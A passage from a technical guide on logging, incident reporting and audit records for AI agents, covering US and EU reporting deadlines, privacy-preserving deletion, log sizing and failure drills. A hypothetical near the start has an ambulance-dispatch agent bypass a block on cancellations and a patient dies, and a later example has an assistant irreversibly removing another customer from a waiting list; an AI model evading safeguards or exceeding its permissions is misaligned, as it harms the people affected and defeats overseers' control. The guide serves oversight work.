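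| SB 53, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | A short description is enough, and the developer may amend it later |
| RAISE Act, to the state of New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred or has grounds for a reasonable belief that it did | A short description is enough, without an analysis of the cause |

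According to the governor's announcement, New York's 72-hour period starts when a developer determines that an incident occurred. Under the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, it could also start when the developer reasonably believed that one had occurred. It is safer for developers to plan for the earlier starting point.

Summaries of the European reporting deadlines can mix those in Article 73 of the AI Act with those in the code of practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days, four-weekly updates and a final report within 60 days. The five-day limit and the schedule for later reports match the code of practice and do not appear in Article 73. A company that makes résumé filters but no general-purpose model could easily follow the code's deadlines by mistake.

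The time limits in Article 73 are also maximums. A report is due immediately once the provider has established that the system probably caused the incident. After a death, it is due as soon as the provider or deployer suspects that the system was the cause.

The EU AI Act lists 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, but because of the postponement, the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a provider has a good argument that it has no high-risk system to report on. The Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025, and it published a draft for comment, with a reporting template, that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025).

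### One incident under all four sets of rules

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, signed the code of practice and built an agent that handles emergency calls for a French ambulance service. It also offers the model in California and New York. On 1 March 2028, the agent bypasses a block on cancelling ambulances and cancels one, and the patient dies.

On 3 March, the ambulance service realises that the agent's action may have contributed to the death. At 10:00 on 6 March, it tells the company that the agent seems to have evaded the block. At 10:00 on 8 March, the company's engineers confirm this from the logs.

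| Rules | Event that starts the clock | First report due by |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, counted from reasonable belief | The message of 6 March | 9 March, 10:00 |
| RAISE Act, counted from determination | The engineers' finding of 8 March | 11 March, 10:00 |
| Article 73, counted from the deployer's awareness | The ambulance service's discovery on 3 March | 13 March |
| Article 73, counted from the provider's awareness | The message of 6 March | 16 March |
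| EU code of practice | The message of 6 March | 16 March |
| SB 53 | The engineers' finding of 8 March | 23 March |

If the agent is still handling calls on 8 March and could do the same again, California's 24-hour rule also applies, and the company must warn an appropriate authority by 10:00 on 9 March.

Article 73 gives two possible dates because of the phrase "or, where applicable, the deployer", and 13 March is the cautious choice. Using that date, the company loses three of its ten days because the ambulance service waited over a weekend before passing on what it knew. A contract could require deployers to pass on such suspicions the same day.

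The company may later have to prove when it became aware of the incident. If the message of 6 March went to a support queue and nobody opened it until 10 March, the company might say its reporting deadlines run from 10 March, and a regulator might disagree. The queue should therefore record when each message arrived and when someone first read it.

The first report to New York could be due before the engineers finish reading the logs, so it should label the cause as unconfirmed. Regulators that count such reports will also have to allow for late ones.

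Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. If the engineers want to retrain the agent or rebuild its harness, they should first notify the authorities and preserve a copy of the old version.

### Keeping logs without keeping too much about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need, delete it when the need ends and, in many cases, erase it on request. The EU left these rules in force when it amended the AI Act. Article 19 of the AI Act allows data protection law to override the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

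The conflict is usually manageable during those six months. Suppose a high-risk résumé filter rejects an applicant on 1 May, and in June the applicant asks the firm to erase everything about the application. The GDPR makes an exception for data a company must keep under EU law, so the firm can normally retain the required log entries until 1 November. The exception doesn't cover a spare copy of the résumé in a developer's test folder.

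After 1 November, the firm needs another reason to keep the entries. A pending discrimination claim would be enough, but a general wish to have good records probably would not. The European draft standard's rule on irreversible harm might support keeping them longer, but a voluntary standard does not by itself create a legal obligation, so the firm would still have to justify the period it chose.

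Collecting less data makes these duties easier to meet. To show how the filter operated, the log could hold an application number, the software version, the time, the score and the reviewer's name. But an investigator asking why the filter rejected more women than men would also need the text the model read. The firm could store this text separately, encrypt it, require two people to approve access, and log each time someone reads it. According to VDE, the ISO draft would require any outside investigator who receives the text to guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

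Replacing names with codes is a weaker measure, because the firm can still identify everyone as long as it has the list that connects codes to names. Even without the list, a rare combination of jobs in a résumé may identify its author. Write-once storage also prevents the firm from removing one applicant's entry before the storage period ends.

### Recovering personal data from a hash

A firm might delete an applicant's phone number but keep its hash so that the log's hash chain still works. But anyone who has the hash can recover the number by guessing, as with email addresses. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possible values, and a computer that tries a billion a second can hash them all in ten seconds. A date of birth within the last 100 years has only about 36,500 possible values.

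Adding a random value, called a salt, before hashing protects one person's phone number only if the salt stays secret. If each record's salt is stored next to its hash, an attacker has to repeat the search for every record. With a million phone numbers, this increases the maximum time from ten seconds to ten million seconds, or about 116 days, but finding one person's number still takes at most ten seconds.

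A secret salt of 128 random bits protects the phone number because the salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the same computer would need roughly 10²² years to try them all. When the firm deletes the phone number, it also has to destroy every copy of that record's salt.

Separate salts are better for deletion than one secret key for the whole log, because with a single key the firm cannot make one applicant's hash unguessable without destroying the key that protects every other applicant's hash.

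### Deleting content without breaking the log

A program can use these salted hashes to remove one field from a record, such as the recipient, time or text of an email, and leave the rest verifiable.

1. The harness hashes each field with its own secret salt.
2. It hashes the three results together and puts this record hash into the log's chain.
3. To delete the text, the firm destroys the text and its salt but keeps the text's hash.
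4. A reader hashes the recipient and the time with their salts, adds the stored hash of the text, and obtains the same record hash as before.

The reader can confirm that the recipient and time are unchanged and that the email had some text, but can no longer learn what the text was.

Encryption is more practical when copies of a record are spread across backups and several companies' systems. The harness encrypts each record with a separate random key before copying it anywhere, and stores the keys separately from the records. The firm erases a record by destroying its key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. The hash chain should cover the encrypted version, because if it covered the readable text, someone could still guess a short text and check the guess against the hash after the key was destroyed.

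| What the firm deletes | What a reader can still verify | What the reader can no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| A record's key | The chain, and that the encrypted record is unchanged | What the record contained |
| The key and the encrypted record, but not its hash | The chain, and that a record existed at that position | What the record contained |
| One field and its salt | The chain and the other fields | What that field contained |
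| All records up to a checkpoint | Every later record, starting from the hash in the checkpoint | Everything before the checkpoint |
| A whole record, including its hash | The records on either side, if outside checkpoints cover them | Whether the firm had a good reason for the gap |

The last option looks the same as tampering, so a firm should keep the hash and add a note with the deletion date, the reason and the approver. The note should not name the person whose data the firm erased.

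Deletion also limits what other people can prove. If the recipient of an erased email later produces a copy, nobody can check it against the log unless the recipient also has the key or salt. Someone who wants to hide the email could exploit this by requesting its deletion, which is one reason to check for open complaints before erasing it.

Destroying an encryption key works as a way of deleting data only if no copy of the key survives. If the firm keeps backups of its key store for 30 days, it can restore the key until the last backup containing it expires. Readable copies of the data may also remain in a monitor's alerts, an incident record or an investigator's notes.

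It is less settled whether destroying the key to an encrypted record legally counts as erasure. The US standards institute NIST accepts key destruction as a way to wipe storage devices, but its guidance does not interpret European law. In 2018, France's data protection authority, CNIL, said that deleting the secret used to generate a hash on a blockchain comes close to the effect of erasure, but it did not declare the two equivalent. A firm that can delete the encrypted record as well as the key should do both.

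### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can order a company to keep records that it has promised users it will delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. OpenAI normally removed chats within 30 days of users deleting them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

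A user who deleted a chat on 20 April could have expected it to be gone by 20 May. But if OpenAI still had the chat when the order arrived, the company had to keep it. OpenAI said the order did not affect its Enterprise and Edu products or business customers with agreements that nothing would be stored.

The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get round newspaper paywalls were more likely to delete their chats, so the surviving logs would understate this practice. Nobody could test this without the deleted chats. OpenAI objected that the preservation order exposed the private conversations of a vast number of people unconnected to the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June.

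The general duty lasted about four and a half months. In October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended it for new data from 26 September. OpenAI could then return to its normal deletion schedule for most users. It still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, as well as new data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 that OpenAI had retained in the ordinary way, so it could not be used to tell whether deleted chats were different.

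Companies that erase data by destroying encryption keys need to prepare for orders like this one. If a company stops deleting its encrypted logs but its key store keeps destroying keys on schedule, the logs it preserves will be unreadable. It should be able to suspend both processes for particular accounts, dates or types of record, because a company that can only preserve everything or nothing will find it harder to ask a court for a narrower order.

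## Running a record system that can be relied on

An operator can preserve only the records it has captured and stored. In its 2023 draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, NIST tells organisations to decide how much log storage they need and how to handle logging errors, but doesn't specify amounts or methods.

### Sizing a deployment

Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents. Each produces five events a second, such as model replies and tool calls, and each event takes up 2 kilobytes in the log.

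| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 2,000 × 5 | 10,000 a second, or 864 million a day |
| Data | 10,000 × 2 kilobytes | 20 megabytes a second |
| Buffer for a six-hour collector outage | 20 megabytes × 21,600 seconds | 432 gigabytes |
| Storage for 183 days | 20 megabytes × 86,400 seconds × 183 | About 316 terabytes before compression |
| Records under each one-minute checkpoint | 10,000 × 60 | 600,000 |

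The buffer is manageable because each agent's share is only 216 megabytes, but it has to be on disk. An agent using OpenTelemetry's standard in-memory queue of 2,048 records would fill it in just under seven minutes.

After an outage, the collector has to process the backlog as well as new records:

catch-up time = backlog ÷ (collector's capacity − normal data rate)

If new records arrive at 20 megabytes a second, a collector that can handle 25 has only 5 to spare and would need 24 hours to clear a 432-gigabyte backlog. A collector that can handle 40 would need six hours. If the collector processes records in order, events reach monitors hours late while it catches up, so new records should have a separate route.

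These figures assume a steady rate, but agents work in bursts. If activity doubled during the outage, the buffer would have to hold 864 gigabytes. The company should measure its own busiest periods, but six hours is a judgement about how long repairs might take.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, published in 2024 with agencies from eight other countries, recommends keeping some logs in "hot" storage, which staff can search quickly, and the rest in cheaper "cold" storage. If the company kept 30 days of logs in hot storage, it would need about 52 terabytes there and 264 terabytes in cold storage. A company that must meet the EU's six-month minimum should plan for 184 days, which adds 1.7 terabytes.

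The directorate also warns that organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an intrusion. Keeping everything that long would take about 947 terabytes of storage. If 1% of the events are actions that change something outside the harness, keeping only those would take about 9.5 terabytes. NIST's draft similarly notes that recording more is not necessarily better.

### Intent and result records

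A harness can log an action before it happens, after it happens, or both. An intent record describes what the agent is about to do, and a result record describes what happened. The choice matters most if the harness crashes during an action, such as sending an email.

| What the harness writes | Crash just before the email goes out | Crash just after the email goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | No record and no email | No record of an email that went out |
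| Intent only | An intent record for an email that never went out | An intent record for an email that went out |
| Both | An intent record without a result | An intent record without a result |

Even when a system records both the intent and the result of each action, the log can't show whether an interrupted email went out. But only interrupted actions lack a result, so investigators know which ones to check. With intent records alone, an interrupted email looks the same as the thousands that went out normally.

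Changing the order of the steps does not remove this uncertainty. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, explains that an action and the record of its result are separate operations, so a crash can always come between them. Databases also log changes before making them, and can then use the log to undo or redo a change. *LogAct* (2026) applies this approach to agents, whose actions can be arbitrary and lack the fixed structure that makes undoing and redoing possible; an agent cannot use its log to unsend an email, for example.

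After a crash, the harness therefore has to find out what happened from the system it was acting on, such as the mail gateway. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, recommends marking such actions "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

Experiments support this advice. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, deliberately causing crashes and other faults while an agent's actions were under way. The system that received the actions kept its own record, so Xu could compare what happened with the information the agent's software had. "Idempotency" means that repeating a request has no further effect, for example because the receiving system ignores requests whose identifier it has already handled.

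Three simpler versions of the software lacked this protection, and each repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials. The full version, which also checked the receiving system's records after a crash, never repeated it. When Xu turned that check off, the software still repeated nothing, but it could not determine whether the action had happened in any of the 100 trials where it crashed just after an action. With the check on, it could determine this in all 100. Preventing duplicates and determining whether an action happened therefore need separate mechanisms.

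In another comparison, Xu removed the records that reserve an action beforehand and confirm it afterwards, along with two related features. All 170 actions then took effect without a final entry in the software's ledger, compared with none in the full version. Because Xu removed the features together, the result does not show which mattered most. The trials also reused 24 invented cases and a receiving system that Xu had built to cooperate. They show that the method can work, but not how often real agents lose track of their actions.

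The protection slows the system considerably and needs more storage. On Linux, the simplest version handled 319 actions a second, a version with a durable log 163, and the full version 42. The full version also stored about 10 kilobytes more per action. If the company with 2,000 agents used it for every event, it would add 100 megabytes a second, five times the size of the log itself. Using it only for the 1% of events that change something outside the harness would add 1 megabyte a second.

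Payments, outgoing emails, deletions and changes to permissions should have both records. A search of the public web usually needs only a record of the result. Reading a password or a customer's file changes nothing, but it can be the first step of a leak, so it should have both too. This division is an engineering judgement that no experiment has tested.

Result records also have to be accurate. Joshi tested one mode of a harness Joshi had built by interrupting a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three tests the command kept running and finished its work. A harness should record the stop request, and record the result only when the command has ended.

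### When logging fails

A buffer holds records while the collector is down, but a full disk or a wrong setting can stop the harness from writing anything. The operator should decide beforehand what the agent does when that happens.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | It can make payments, delete data or change permissions | Anyone who can break the logging can also stop the agent |
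| Allow only reversible actions | Most of its work is drafting or editing files with a version history | The harness has to know which actions are reversible |
| Continue and mark the gap | Its actions can do little harm, or stopping would be more dangerous | Investigators may never learn what happened during the gap |

NIST's catalogue of security controls, which CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces, contains similar options. An optional control calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation when logging fails, unless the organisation has another way to log. NIST leaves the choice to each organisation.

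According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, the widely used password and key store Vault does not answer requests when none of its enabled log destinations can record them, because ignoring such failures would give attackers an opening. A second destination keeps Vault working if the first returns an error. But if either destination accepts a write and never finishes it, requests hang even though the other still works. An agent harness with two log destinations should therefore put a time limit on each write.

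Restricting an agent to reversible actions is difficult. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Some actions are also reversible only because a log contains the earlier value. If an agent overwrites a customer's address while logging is down, the old address may be lost. The operator should therefore classify an action as reversible only if it could be undone without the log.

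The agent should not make this classification. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from five countries advise operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

A harness that stops when it cannot write a record has to stop at the intent record, before the action runs. Xu's full version saved its evidence after each action and did not mark the action as complete if the save failed. When Xu made these saves fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. Leaving an action unmarked does not undo it, so a failed result record should block the next action and prompt a check of the current one.

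If the agent continues, the harness can count the events it fails to log. Once logging works again, the harness should write a record with the start and end of the gap, the cause and the count. For one agent in the example, a 12-minute gap would cover about 3,600 events. If the harness crashes during the gap, it loses the count. But if it saves its latest sequence number somewhere else, a jump in the numbers can still show roughly how many events are missing.

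CSF Tools' *03.03.04*, which reproduces a related NIST requirement, also lists overwriting the oldest records as a possible response. This suits a device with little memory and nothing important to hide. It is a poor default for agents, because an intruder could erase the records of the start of an attack by generating more events.

### Measures to track

The operator needs to measure its records regularly to tell whether they would be good enough for an investigation. The target values below are engineering judgements for an agent that handles sensitive work.

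| Measure | How to calculate it | Example target |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | Second writer's entries that have a match in the agents' logs ÷ all its entries | 99.99% for each type of action |
| Delivery delay | Storage time − event time | Median of 1 second, 99th percentile of 30 seconds |
| Clock error | The largest error limit on any machine | 100 milliseconds |
| Age of the last verified checkpoint | Time since an outside party last confirmed that the log matched | 1 hour |
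| Retrieval time | Time from a request until an investigator has the whole case | 4 hours |

At 10,000 events a second, a system with a 99.99% capture rate misses one event every second, or 86,400 a day. The operator should calculate the rate separately for emails, payments and other important actions, and investigate each miss. A small sample is weak evidence of a high capture rate. By the 3/n rule, the operator would have to match about 30,000 emails without a miss to be confident of meeting the 99.99% target.

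The median delay is the time within which half the records arrive, and the 99th percentile is the time within which 99% do. Suppose 98% of records take one second, and the other 2% come from agents with a bad connection and take an hour. The median is then one second, and the 99th percentile is an hour. A problem with ten of the 2,000 agents would not show up even in the 99th percentile, because those agents produce only 0.5% of the records, so the operator should also list the slowest agents. Records that never arrive have no delay to measure, so the report should include the number of missing sequence numbers.

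The Australian Signals Directorate's 2024 guidance recommends timestamps in milliseconds and more than one time source. A timestamp in milliseconds can still be wrong by five seconds, so the operator should also track the maximum error of its clocks.

If the company makes checkpoints every minute but an outside party compares them with the log only once a week, up to 6 billion records are unchecked at any time.

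Retrieval time depends heavily on how the company organises its logs. Suppose an investigator needs 30 days of one agent's records. Without an index, a program that reads 500 megabytes a second would need about 29 hours to search 52 terabytes, a large part of the 72 hours New York will allow for an incident report. With an index by agent, the program would read only 26 gigabytes, in less than a minute. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends standard fields, including an identifier for the agent, and saved queries for common investigations. AWS cites no measurements, but the calculation supports its advice.

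The investigator also needs records from outside the log, such as the gateway's entries and the policy version in force. The time should include the wait for other teams and companies to supply them.

### Test records and drills

Good figures can hide a fault that affects only rare events or old records. Operators can look for such faults deliberately.

| Check | Faults it finds | Faults it can miss |
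|---|---|---|
| Planted test records | Missing event types, slow delivery, renamed fields, monitors that raise no alert | Loss that spares the test records |
| Restore drills | Lost encryption keys, unreadable backups, missing access rights | Events that the harness never logged |
| Periodic verification | Damaged files, and records that someone changed or deleted after the checkpoint | Entries that were false from the start |
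| Deliberate crashes and outages | Duplicate actions, wrong results, agents that continue when they should stop | Faults at moments that nobody tested |

A program can plant a test record by performing a harmless action with a known result, then checking that the expected entries appear everywhere they should. It might send an email to an internal mailbox every hour and look for it in the transcript, the gateway's log and the monitor's alerts. Like a heartbeat, the test has to take the same route as the real records, so it should begin with a real action. A customer that had created and deleted a test key every day could have noticed OpenAI's missing audit events within a day.

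Partial losses take longer to find. By the 3/n rule, the company needs about 300 test records to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that destroys 1% of records at random. That takes 12 and a half days at one test an hour, or five hours at one a minute. Testing one agent won't detect a fault in another agent's harness, so the company should rotate the tests through all 2,000 agents. An adversary who recognises the test records can leave them alone and delete others.

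In a restore drill, someone who did not build the system picks an old case at random and tries to reconstruct it on a clean machine from the backups. The drill should include decrypting the records and comparing them with a checkpoint from an outside party. The drill also shows how long retrieval is likely to take. Restoring all 316 terabytes at 1 gigabyte a second would take about 3.7 days, longer than New York's deadline, so staff should practise restoring a single case.

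Periodic verification means rereading the stored records and comparing their hashes with the checkpoints. To cover all 316 terabytes every 30 days, the company would have to read about 122 megabytes a second, six times as fast as its agents write. It has to budget for this read capacity when it buys the storage, or it will probably verify only recent records.

To test crash recovery, Joshi suggests stopping the harness at fixed points before, during and after a tool call, then restarting it and checking the log. Joshi's own harness kept a readable log in these tests, but after a crash it labelled some actions "outcome unknown" when they had never started, which would have wasted an investigator's time. Joshi also recommends starting two copies of the harness on one log, which could reveal the kind of overwriting that Jing measured. HashiCorp's tutorial *Recover blocked audit devices* shows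 how Vault behaves when a network log destination blocks. Operators can simulate a similar outage on a test copy of their agents to check that the agents stop, restrict themselves or continue as planned.

NIST's draft guide tells organisations to check that logging is on and working normally, but does not specify how often. A reasonable schedule would be hourly test records, monthly verification and a restore drill every three months, with extra tests after each change to the harness or the model.

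### Matching protection to stakes

Few deployments need all of this. The table compares a museum chatbot, which answers questions about opening hours and has no tools, with an agent that holds credentials for production systems (the live systems a company's customers use).

| | Museum chatbot | Agent with production credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harm | A visitor arrives when the museum is closed | Deleted data, leaked data or an interrupted service |
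| Records | Question, answer and software version | Intent and result for every consequential action, with the approval and the account used |
| Second writer | None | The production systems' own logs, under separate administrators |
| If logging fails | Continue and mark the gap | Stop before the next consequential action |
| Checkpoints | None, or one a day | One a minute, held by an outside party |
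| Tests | One test question a day | Hourly test actions, monthly verification and regular drills |

If the chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day of 20 kilobytes each, 183 days of logs take up 3.7 gigabytes, so storage is hardly a concern. Privacy matters more because visitors may type in personal details that the museum doesn't need. AWS recommends removing personal data before logs reach storage, which suits the chatbot. For the other agent, removing it could destroy evidence, such as the address that received a leaked file, so its operator should encrypt such fields instead.

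The five countries' agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so giving an agent production credentials already goes beyond their advice. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete log records. Both should be minimum conditions for the agent in the table.

Some of the more expensive measures have better evidence behind them than others. Xu's trials support intent records and checks against the receiving system, and the experiments by Dai and colleagues support a second writer. The intervals between checkpoints and drills rest on judgement, as does most official guidance. In October 2026, NIST was still preparing versions of its security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, whose title uses the US government's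 new term for AI.

An agent's category can change without any change to its model. If the museum lets its chatbot issue refunds, the chatbot can lose the museum money and affect other people's bookings. Before the first refund, the museum should start keeping intent records and set up a way to compare them with the payment provider's log, because it cannot recreate the intent records after a dispute.
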